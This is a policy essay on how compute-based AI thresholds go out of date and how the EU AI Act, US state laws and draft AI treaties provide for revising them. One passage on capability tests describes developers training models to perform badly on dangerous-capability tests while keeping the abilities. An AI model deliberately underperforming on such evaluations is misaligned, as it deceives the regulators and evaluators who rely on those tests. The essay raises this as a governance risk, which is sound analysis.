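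The AI Diffusion Rule was never tested in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. On 12 May 2026, GAO decided that this announcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress before it could take effect. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule therefore "remains legally in effect". On Pillsbury's reading, the limit of 10^26 operations also remains in effect until the department properly repeals it.

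## How quickly would an AI threshold go out of date?

If governments set a compute threshold to catch AI models with a particular ability and took 20 months to update it, the threshold would probably be between 6 and 100 times too high by then. Over the same period, the largest training runs would grow about 15-fold, so developers would be asking governments to raise the threshold when it needed to be lowered. A capability threshold avoids this conflict but depends on tests, which also go out of date. One of the hardest recent tests lasted 14 months.

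### What the number measures

A compute threshold applies to the total number of operations in a training run. A company running 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips at 40 per cent of full speed would take 93 days to perform about 10^25 operations, the level at which stricter EU rules begin.

Compute stands in for capability because models make predictably fewer errors as developers increase compute, data and model size, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Practical abilities also improve, but less evenly, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article. For instance, early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, and the ability appeared only in versions trained with about 2 × 10^22 operations.

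A training-compute threshold also has practical advantages. A developer can estimate the compute before training starts, when there is no model to test, and a regulator can check it afterwards against the chip-hours that a cloud company billed. A high threshold spares universities and small firms, since few organisations can afford training runs like the one for GPT-4, which OpenAI's chief executive said had cost more than $100 million.

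### The drift formula

Suppose a threshold of C operations catches every model with some worrying ability on the day it takes effect. Developers then find better methods and better data, so the compute needed for that ability falls by a factor g each year. This factor is the algorithmic efficiency gain. After t years, the threshold that catches the same ability is:

C / g^t

Adding the Novichok agents to the Chemical Weapons Convention's list took 600 days, or about 20 months. The table shows how the same delay (t = 20/12 years) would affect a threshold that started at 10^25 FLOP.

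| Yearly gain (g) | Compute needed halves every | Fall over 20 months | Threshold needed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 months | 6-fold | 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 6 | 4.6 months | 20-fold | 5 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 16 | 3 months | 100-fold | 10^23 FLOP |

If g were 6, a developer could by then reach the worrying ability with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the old threshold. Drafters could allow for the delay by starting with a lower threshold, but they would need to know g to choose it.

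### Estimates of the efficiency gain

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, compares the main estimates of g in its article *The least understood driver of AI progress*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives one of these estimates. The highest comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), and the lowest from the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

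| Source | Estimate of g | Range given | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2 | – | Experiments on small models, extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP |
| Epoch AI, 2024 estimate | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | Statistical model of language models from 2012 to 2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1 to 50 | Scores on many tests, combined into one scale |
| Epoch AI, later best guess | 10 | 2 to 50 | The author's judgement of all the evidence |
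| MIRI | 16 or 60 | 2 to 200, around an overall guess of 20 | Trend in the least compute that reached each score |

Ho and colleagues placed 179 models on a single scale of ability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. To estimate the effect of compute alone, they compared models within families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta had trained each family with the same methods but different amounts of compute. On average, ability rose by 0.168 points each time compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). The best models improved by 0.297 points a year more than their extra compute could explain. To get one year of that additional improvement from compute alone, a developer would need e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute.

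The answer depends heavily on the Llama family. The first two families give gains of 5 and 4 a year, but Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the researchers don't know why.

MIRI used a simpler method. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, it fitted a line through the models that had reached the score with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average, but individual lines range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that the result was due to two models with unusually wasteful training, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. When the author removed both, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average dropped to 44-fold. The critic accepted the correction but still distrusted the method. Even so, the critic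 expected a roughly 13-fold fall between September 2025 and September 2026.

All these estimates rest on little data, because many companies don't publish their training compute and few benchmarks last long enough to show a trend. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million.

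Estimates of g may also be biased because developers with better methods may use more or less compute than others. If they use more, researchers will credit compute with some of what the methods achieved, and the estimate will be too low. If they use less, the estimate will be too high. *Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress* shows with a simulation that the error can be large in either direction.

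*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that some of the measured efficiency gain may come from larger training runs instead of new ideas. Its experiments compared an older design for language models, the LSTM, with the Transformer, which replaced it. At 10^15 operations the modern Transformer needed about 6 times less compute for the same result, but at 3 × 10^16 it needed 26 times less. The same invention saved more as training runs grew. If this explains part of the measured gain, a treaty that capped training compute would also slow the efficiency gain, whereas a rule that only required developers to report large training runs would not. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the conclusion about current models requires a 100,000-fold extrapolation. Epoch AI also attributes much of the gain to better training data, and a cap might not slow improvements in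 data.

Other published figures cover a similar range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI, gives 2 to 6. In 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, guessed about 4, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

The lower figures are probably too low for setting a threshold. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from broad data, and not what developers add afterwards. It also measures progress in general, whereas a threshold has to cover developers who are copying existing abilities. Copying is usually easier, because the leader has shown that the ability is possible and its model can supply training data. MIRI measured this kind of catching up. Drafters would do better to plan for a g of about 10 than 3, and to expect that estimate to be wrong.

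Some researchers would avoid repeated updates by defining the threshold in "effective compute", such as 10^25 FLOP at 2023 levels of efficiency, much as governments adjust pensions for inflation. Governments can use an official inflation rate to adjust pensions, but nobody publishes an agreed rate of efficiency improvement (g).

### The pressure to raise the number

Developers keep using more compute, even though each ability requires less of it over time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute for the models that use the most has grown about 5-fold a year, so a fixed threshold covers more models every year. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* counted two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2017 and more than 200 by the time it was written.

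At that rate, the largest training runs grow about 15-fold in 20 months. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to rise to about 1.5 × 10^26 over that time to keep covering only the few largest models. With g at 6, it would have to fall to 5 × 10^23 to keep covering models with the same ability, which is almost 300 times lower than the threshold for the largest models.

Erben and colleagues have already recommended raising the EU's threshold tenfold and reviewing it periodically, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

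A higher threshold can be reasonable. Every extra model it covers takes up developers' and regulators' time, and most models below the frontier have done no serious harm. Experience may show that models of a certain size are safe, or defences may improve. The largest models are also the most likely to have new abilities, so a regulator with few staff might sensibly start with them.

Raising an AI compute threshold does not address dangerous models that have become cheaper to train. A model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon is just as dangerous when it is trained with a hundredth of the compute, and far more people could afford to train it. US officials accepted a similar risk when they kept raising the limits on computer exports in the 1990s.

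The disagreement is about what the threshold is for. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises governments to choose thresholds that match the purpose of the rule. A government would need to raise its threshold over time if it wanted an early look at the newest models, but lower it if it wanted to control a known danger. If it wanted both, two thresholds would work better than a compromise between them.

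The falling threshold would eventually become impractical. One A100 chip running for a year at 40 per cent of full speed performs about 4 × 10^21 operations. If an ability needs 10^25 FLOP today, a single chip could reach it with a year of training after about seven years of progress at g = 3, a little over four at g = 6, and under three at g = 16. The trend may well slow before then, and some abilities may never be achievable with such a small training run. Still, Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects that continued progress would eventually make it infeasible to control AI through compute. He would restrict research that makes AI more efficient, which would be much more intrusive than counting operations.

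### What a training threshold misses

Developers can get better results from a trained model by letting it reason for longer, or by having it attempt a problem many times and keeping the best answer. Both methods use more inference, which is the computing used to run a model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that existing thresholds attach no duties to inference. A developer could therefore train a smaller model that stays below the threshold, and make up some of the difference in performance by using more computing each time the model runs.

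Governments would also find inference harder to monitor than training. Barnett notes that a leading model might need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run. The problem is smaller if a dangerous task takes a lot of inference, because it would then need a large data centre that governments could already be watching.

A compute threshold can also miss models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance with 3 per cent of its training compute, according to Epoch AI. The usual count includes only the compute used to train the small model, not the compute used to make the larger one. A rule could add the compute used to generate the training data, as the EU's does, but that is usually a small fraction of the compute used to make the larger model.

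Fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower material, can also raise a model's abilities above the level a threshold was meant to catch. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* estimates that fine-tuning and similar improvements can have the same effect as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. It suggests a safety buffer, which means setting the threshold below the level that causes concern. A buffer for the full 30-fold improvement would lower a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, before any allowance for drift.

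Some dangerous models are too small for any practical threshold to cover. Researchers set MegaSyn, a drug discovery tool, to search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. It produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical weapons agents.

A lower threshold would narrow some of these gaps, but regulators still couldn't use it to measure inference or identify a chemistry model. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want regulators to be able to replace the metric as well as the value. Regulators would also need a deadline for doing so, given how long the United States took to replace MTOPS.

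### Capability thresholds and their tests

A capability threshold applies to any model that can do a certain thing, however little compute went into it, so it needs no correction for efficiency gains or distillation. But someone has to measure the ability, and Ho and colleagues report that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months. Once the best models score close to 100 per cent, their scores are too similar to show which is more capable.

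FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI changed the test between them. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. A treaty that named this test would have had to specify the version, and might have been left with the faulty one.

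METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model can complete half the time. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a time horizon of about three and a half hours, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in March 2026. METR then warned, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The scale has no upper limit, but METR has too few long tasks to measure the newest models on it.

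A test that has expired can still support an old threshold. If a rule applied to every model that solved half the Tier 4 problems, it would cover GPT-6 Astra, and the test would still identify weaker models that met the threshold. An expired test becomes a problem when governments want a higher threshold. For example, a rule that began at a time horizon of one month could not rely on METR's present tasks.

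The scale that Ho and colleagues built is a partial remedy. It links old tests to new ones through models tested on both, so a regulator could replace an outdated test without moving the threshold. However, it reduces ability to a single number. Claude models scored higher than the scale predicted on a programming test and lower on one that used images. A model could likewise have a middling overall score and be unusually good at breaking into computers, so a regulator would still need separate tests for each danger.

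Capability tests also come late, because a developer can't know the result until it has a model. It is much easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, and small changes in a question's wording can alter the score.

Developers normally want high test scores because they attract customers, but a rule that begins at a certain score may give them a reason to stay below it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns that developers could train a model to do badly on known tests of dangerous abilities without removing the abilities. Nvidia had to sacrifice some performance when it designed chips to fit under American export limits, but a developer might be able to make its model fail a test without losing any.

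A government could have the same motive under a treaty, especially if a high score would bring foreign inspectors into a military laboratory. Secret tests and full access for independent evaluators would make cheating harder, but a government with something to hide could refuse that access.

Bommasani and colleagues and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* favour using compute as a first filter and then testing the models above the threshold. This makes sense because counting operations takes much less work than thorough testing. But the threshold still goes out of date, so a model with the worrying ability could fall below it and go untested.

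## How do AI laws and draft AI treaties provide for changing their thresholds?

The European Union's AI Act already uses compute as a first filter. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can change that threshold without a new law. France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold by July 2025, but it does not seem to have changed as of autumn 2026.

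Researchers have drafted treaties that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. They worry mainly about having to lower that limit over time, whereas France and Germany want the EU to raise its threshold. The drafts differ most in who would decide on a change and what would happen if they disagreed.

### How the Commission can change the EU's number

Below the EU's threshold, developers of general-purpose models mainly have to document their models and respect copyright, as Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* explains. Above it, they must also assess risks, attack their own models to find weaknesses, meet cybersecurity requirements and report serious incidents to the Commission.

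Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but more efficient hardware makes training runs cheaper, which is a reason to raise it if the aim is to cover only the leading models. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators, so it could consider test results as well as compute.

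The Commission would make the change by delegated act, the kind of rule it uses to update the EU's export-control list. The procedure is in Article 97, as restated in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026):

1. The Commission adopts the act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council.
2. Each of them has three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three.
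3. If neither objects, the act takes effect. It can take effect sooner if both say they will not object.

Under this silence procedure, a new threshold adopted by the Commission takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. The EU's founding treaties require a majority of all members for Parliament to object and a qualified majority for the Council, so one government cannot block a new threshold. Governments also cannot opt out of it. If neither body objects, the threshold would apply in all 27 EU countries within about six months of the Commission adopting the act.

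Parliament or the Council can also take this power away from the Commission at any time, although changes already in force would stand. The Commission holds the power for five years from 1 August 2024. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal at least three months before the first period ends.

Even when the threshold is outdated, the Commission can designate a model below it as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent experts. But it would have to find the model first, because developers have no duty to notify the Commission about models below the threshold.

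### Why the number has not moved

Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, written for the regulatory news service MLex, that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, also supported a revision, and wanted a way for developers to show that a model does not deserve the "systemic" label. The Act already lets developers argue this in exceptional cases, so the experts presumably wanted something easier to use.

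The Commission planned to brief the member states on 18 September 2025. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that in April 2026 it still had not committed to an update. He noted that the threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months.

Outsiders can't tell exactly how many models are above the 10^25 FLOP line. Austria's regulator lists Meta's Llama 3 405B as one of them, at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, so the number above 10^25 must have been smaller then. The news site Arab 48 reported that in August 2026 the Commission asked more than 30 companies about their safety and security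 measures. That gives a rough idea of how many developers it is watching, though some may not have a model above the line.

When the EU's lawmakers amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus, they left the threshold in Article 51 unchanged. The regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems and banned systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. Its new version of Article 97 still includes the Commission's power to change the threshold. This was roughly what the Commission had wanted, since in 2025 it preferred to keep the threshold separate from the wider effort to simplify EU digital rules.

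Slow procedure can't explain the delay. The whole omnibus package became law about eight months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025, and a delegated act changing one number would have needed less agreement.

Bertuzzi points to a conflict between keeping the rules current and keeping them predictable. Companies had prepared for the Commission's enforcement powers to begin on 2 August 2026, and a new threshold that spring would have changed who was covered shortly before that date. There is probably also a political reason to leave the threshold unchanged. Raising it would exempt some models from safety duties, while lowering it would cover more of the companies that France and Germany wanted to spare. Leaving it unchanged requires no decision. The IAEA's board also has an easy way to change its inspection lists, and has gone much longer without using it.

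In October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, defended the Act's ability to keep pace with AI, according to Arab 48. She mentioned the advice of a scientific panel of 60 experts. The threshold seems not to have changed by then.

### California, New York and the lack of a treaty

California and New York both use a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's main definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to recommend updates. The legislature would have to pass another law to adopt them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also sets its threshold in the statute. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will report every year.

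No international agreement in force appears to set a compute threshold. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, opened for signature in 2024, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law in general terms and sets no compute threshold. Treaty clauses for changing such a threshold therefore exist only in drafts.

### Three drafts with the same ceiling

The earliest of the three drafts is in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) by Andrea Miotti, who was then at the AI company Conjecture. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote the most detailed one. The third is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Article IV of that draft sets the limits, and Article XIV covers revision.

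| | Miotti | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training banned above | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Training supervised above | 10^21 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| Who changes the limits | Not settled; later a new agency | A technical body, subject to US and Chinese vetoes | A technical secretariat, with a majority of the council |
| Who changes the articles | No clause | The United States and China | All the parties |
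| Review conference | At least once a year | Every three years | Every three years |

The two later drafts also ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train an existing model. Scher and colleagues explain that many models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP are already public, so a treaty could not stop people from using them but could limit how much people improve them.

### Miotti's yearly conference

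Miotti assumes that the compute limits in his draft treaty will go out of date. Article III calls them "imperfect proxies" and recognises that dangerous AI will need less compute over time. The parties would therefore meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ban.

Under Article X of the draft, the conference would only "discuss possible changes". The draft has no voting rule, no amendment clause and no date on which a new threshold would take effect. Under the Vienna Convention's default rules, a lower threshold would bind only the parties that accepted it, and the others could lawfully keep training larger models.

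In the longer term, Miotti proposes an international agency that would adjust both limits itself. But the parties only promise to negotiate in good faith about creating it, with no deadline. The agency would also research powerful AI, and it could lift the ban if it found compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely, so it would be judging its own work.

The definition of FLOP is a smaller problem. Miotti counts 32-bit operations, but most training now uses shorter ones. Read literally, the limit would miss much of a modern training run even if the parties updated the number every year. Scher and colleagues avoid this by counting all operations in two ways, as 16-bit equivalents and in whatever format the developer used, and taking the higher total.

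### Thirty days, then two governments

Scher and colleagues would give most of the power to an Executive Council, which would start with two members, the United States and China, and could add others later. The council would decide by consensus and appoint a Director-General to run the technical body that carries out the agreement.

The Director-General can change a FLOP limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it, which requires both governments to agree. Suppose tests showed that a model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP could help someone design a dangerous virus. The Director-General could lower the limit from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP the same day, but if China withheld its approval, the limit would return to 10^24 after thirty days. By comparison, a change to the Chemical Weapons Convention's list takes about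 a year even when no one opposes it.

Either government could probably end the change before the thirty days were up, because each can veto the technical body's decisions. The draft does not prohibit the Director-General from reissuing the change after it lapses, but either government could veto it again.

The draft is ambiguous about whether less urgent changes need the council's approval. Under Article III, the technical body "proposes" changes to technical definitions, which suggests that they do. Under Article XIV, the body can make such changes itself, subject to a veto. The difference would matter if one government stopped attending meetings, as Russia did with New START's commission, because its absence would block a change that needed approval but not one that only a veto could stop.

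The technical body would also gather evidence on whether the limits need revising, because Article XIII lets it test models trained within them. Developers would have to report every training run above 10^22 FLOP in advance and hand over copies of the model on request, so the body could track how capable models trained with a given amount of compute were. This is better than the arrangement for the IAEA's inspection lists, where no expert group exists until the board creates one.

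### What a deadlock would do

Scher and colleagues present consensus as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits. Consensus would protect against a formal increase. But a fixed limit gets weaker as training methods improve, so a government that wanted a weaker limit could get one by refusing every reduction.

The draft has two defences against this. One is a ban on research into better ways of training AI, which would slow the improvement if governments could enforce it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. That is at the low end of the published range, so if the ban were poorly enforced, the compute needed might fall faster than they expect.

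The other defence is more reliable. Every training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so if the two governments could not agree to lower the threshold for the ban, either could still refuse a run it thought too dangerous. It could also use this power to obstruct a rival's harmless projects. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval, so if a dangerous ability became possible below that level, the two governments would have to agree on a new threshold.

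If the council lowered the ban's threshold to 10^23 operations, it would probably also have to reduce the number of chips that owners may keep outside monitored buildings. The draft allows up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, about ten weeks to perform 10^23, and two years to perform 10^24.

The Director-General's emergency power sensibly covers both thresholds, but an emergency change lasts thirty days, which may be too short for the second. When the agreement first takes effect, governments have 120 days to find their chips and move them into monitored buildings. If complying with a later reduction took as long, the emergency change would expire before the owners had finished. The draft also has no rule for a training run that is legal when it starts but exceeds a new limit set while it is running.

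### The parties without a vote

The United States and China could also amend the articles of this draft by themselves. An amendment takes effect when the council agrees, and no one else has to ratify it. Other parties may send recommendations, which the council doesn't have to adopt, and may attend the review conference every three years.

None of the treaties described so far gives two governments this much power over the rest. Scher and colleagues argue that having fewer deciders makes the agreement more flexible, and that these two countries lead in AI anyway. But a government that disliked a new limit could not opt out of it without withdrawing from the agreement. Withdrawal would take twelve months' notice, and during that time the government would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Many governments would hesitate to join on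 those terms, particularly if they hoped to develop their own AI industry. The council could admit a few of them as members, but each new member would also have a veto.

### The version on the book's website

The text on the book's website has almost the same limits as the MIRI paper but different voting rules. Article IV lets the Technical Secretariat modify the thresholds. Article XIV requires a majority vote of the Executive Council for changes to definitions and methods under Article IV, which appears to include the thresholds. One government therefore could not block a lower limit, although it could under the MIRI paper.

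The same rule also makes it easier to raise the limit, even though exempting a single project is harder. The council needs a two-thirds majority to let a medical or self-driving project exceed 10^24 FLOP. On a council of 15, that exemption would need ten votes, two more than raising the limit for everybody. The drafters may have wanted exceptions to be rare, but a project's supporters would have a reason to seek a higher general limit instead.

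Article XIV also requires the slower amendment procedure for "fundamental revisions" to the articles, but it does not specify how large a change to a number would count as fundamental. A majority might be entitled to raise the ban's threshold from 10^24 to 2 × 10^24 FLOP without an amendment. If it raised the threshold to 10^27, little would remain of the treaty, and the outvoted governments would surely argue that this required an amendment. New START dealt with a similar question by barring its commission from changing substantive rights or obligations.

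The amendment procedure seems to contradict itself. Any party may propose an amendment, and a third of the parties must support considering it. Paragraph 4 then requires all parties to accept it, with no negative votes. But under paragraph 5, a proposal recommended by the Executive Council counts as approved unless a party rejects it within 90 days.

Suppose the council recommends an amendment to 100 parties, and 60 accept it in writing while 40 do not reply. The amendment would fail under paragraph 4, because 40 parties have not accepted it, but would pass under paragraph 5 on the ninetieth day.

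A possible explanation is that the two rules draw on the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose rules they resemble. The convention applies the first rule to its articles and the second to technical changes in its annexes. The website's text includes both without assigning them to different kinds of change. Paragraph 1 already lets the secretariat make technical changes with a council majority, which counts against reading paragraph 5 as covering only those changes. Article XIV also omits the convention's next step, a vote by all the parties if one of them objects.

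The two later drafts also differ on what happens if the agency does not answer a developer who wants to train a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Under the draft on the book's website, the developer may go ahead after 30 days without a response, although the agency can extend that period as often as it likes. Under the MIRI paper's draft, the developer must wait for the inspectors' written approval. An understaffed agency would therefore allow too much training under the first draft and too little under the second.

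### When to relax a limit

All three drafts cover how to keep a limit tight more fully than how to decide when it is no longer needed. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines eight earlier arrangements, including the NPT and the Paris Agreement on climate change, and finds that none defines the conditions under which it would end because it had achieved its purpose. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied government can leave.

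Finke imagines an agreement between NATO's members and China that caps training compute and raises the cap in steps. He judges possible conditions for raising it by four criteria, in this order of importance:

- **Accuracy:** whether the condition shows that the risks have really fallen, even when companies try to satisfy it without making AI safer.
- **Sovereignty:** whether governments keep a plausible way out if their view of the risks changes.
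- **Verifiability:** whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met.
- **Precedent:** whether similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

No option does well on all four. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify and has plenty of precedents, but it would arrive whether or not AI had become safe. Developers who expected the cap to expire could also spend the last year preparing a much larger training run. A period without AI accidents is fairly easy to verify, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could deliberately cause an accident. The absence of accidents with small models also would not show that larger ones were safe.

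Finke rates progress in safety research and in society's readiness for AI as the most accurate condition, but it is hard to turn into a test. He describes a system that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours without any of them getting harmful answers on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. If governments had raised the cap after the first test, they would have relied on a result that did not hold up in the public challenge.

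A council of experts could judge the evidence instead. But governments might weigh the dangers differently from the experts, for example by caring more about unemployment than about losing control of AI, and they would be reluctant to let a council decide for them.

Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The cap would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would work out conditions for raising it that address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. The parties would then have to agree to these conditions. If they did not, they could agree to extend the cap for two years or let the agreement end.

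Finke's draft requires agreement to extend the cap, so the cap apparently disappears if the parties deadlock, whereas in the other drafts the old limit stays in force. A government that wanted to resume large-scale training would only have to refuse every proposal until the five years were over. When the Stockholm Convention's exemptions expire, the user of a dangerous chemical has to argue for continuing to use it, but here the governments that wanted to keep the restriction would have to argue for it. Finke suggests that agreement among a chosen subset of the parties might be enough, which would make a deadlock less likely, but he doesn't say which parties.

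### Four months' notice

A party to Finke's agreement could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Miotti's draft requires six months and the MIRI paper twelve. Finke cites a study of 86 international agreements, roughly seven in ten of which had a notice period longer than four months.

Finke derives the notice period for withdrawal from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months. If the parties had to give longer notice than that, the outside country could catch up while they were still bound. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause altogether if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing leading AI, because governments have used such clauses controversially,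 most famously when North Korea withdrew from the NPT.

The calculation depends heavily on the cap. Finke assumes a cap so high that reaching it would take a large American data centre. At the 10^24 FLOP in the three drafts, 1,000 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of full speed would need only about 29 days, and a country could probably install that many chips in an existing building. A country outside the treaty could then finish its training run well before a four-month notice period ended. But a shorter notice period would give the remaining parties less time to respond to a member that was leaving to train a larger model itself.

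## Which update procedure would suit an AI threshold?

The Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure for updating its schedules is the closest existing fit for an AI threshold. Changes bind every party, and a single government can delay a change but not prevent it. However, a change takes about a year even when nobody objects, so an AI agreement would also need an official who could lower the threshold immediately and keep it down until the parties voted.

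### One proposal, six procedures

Suppose an agreement with 100 parties bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires permission for runs above 10^22. Its technical body finds that 10^23 FLOP now produces the capability that took 10^24 when the parties signed. The same day, a party proposes lowering the ban to 10^23. The table shows how long the change would take under six procedures if it passed, on these assumptions:

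- The finding replaces any further scientific review. This flatters the Rotterdam and Stockholm procedures, whose reviews can take years.
- The next conference is six months away, and the proposal gets onto its agenda. Under Wassenaar, the proposal enters at the start of the yearly cycle in January.
- Later steps take as long as they did in known cases: four months under Rotterdam, 18 under Stockholm, nine for a Montreal adjustment, and eleven and a half for Wassenaar changes to reach EU law. The slower figure for the Chemical Weapons Convention comes from the Novichok case.
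- The compute needed for the capability keeps falling 3-fold or 6-fold a year, even with the agreement in force.
- Every party can enforce the new limit on the day it takes effect.

| Procedure | Time to effect | Who can block it | Which parties stay unbound | Further fall at 3× a year | Further fall at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam | 10 months | Any party | None | 2.5-fold | 4.5-fold |
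| Stockholm | 24 months | More than a quarter of those voting | Those that opt out, and opt-in states that do not accept | 9-fold | 36-fold |
| Montreal adjustment | 15 months | More than a third of those voting, or half of either group | None that accepted the original limit | 4-fold | 9-fold |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 12 months unopposed, 20 if one party objects | More than a third of those voting | None | 3-fold or 6-fold | 6-fold or 20-fold |
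| Wassenaar | 22 months | Any member | None, but the commitment is only political | 7.5-fold | 27-fold |
| 30-day emergency order | Same day | The United States or China | None while it lasts | None | None |

The last two columns show how much further the compute requirement falls, beyond the original tenfold drop, before the new limit applies.

If one leading AI state objected, the limit would stay at 10^24 under the Rotterdam and Wassenaar procedures, although other Wassenaar members could adopt the lower limit in parallel. Under the Stockholm procedure, the other 99 parties could adopt the lower limit, but the objector could opt out. Only the Montreal and Chemical Weapons Convention procedures would bind the objector permanently. The emergency order would bind the objector for up to a month, then lapse if the objector was the United States or China.

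Under the slow procedures, a limit might be more than ten times too high when it takes effect. If the compute needed for a capability fell sixfold a year, a developer could reach it with less than 10^22 FLOP, and so without needing permission, by the time a 10^23 limit took effect under Stockholm, Wassenaar or a contested Chemical Weapons Convention vote. A second finding would also have arrived by then, because a tenfold fall takes only about 15 months at that rate, compared with about 25 months if the compute needed fell threefold a year.

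The proposer could allow for the delay by proposing a lower threshold. Under the Stockholm Convention's procedure, at 3× a year, it would have to propose about 10^22 instead of 10^23. But delegates would be voting on a forecast, and a reluctant government could fairly reply that nobody had yet shown a dangerous model of that size.

### Why one opt-out can defeat a cap

An opt-out does limited damage to a trade list because most of the benefit remains. If 100 countries each import the same amount of a hazardous chemical and three reject a new control, the other 97 still get the information and protection it offers.

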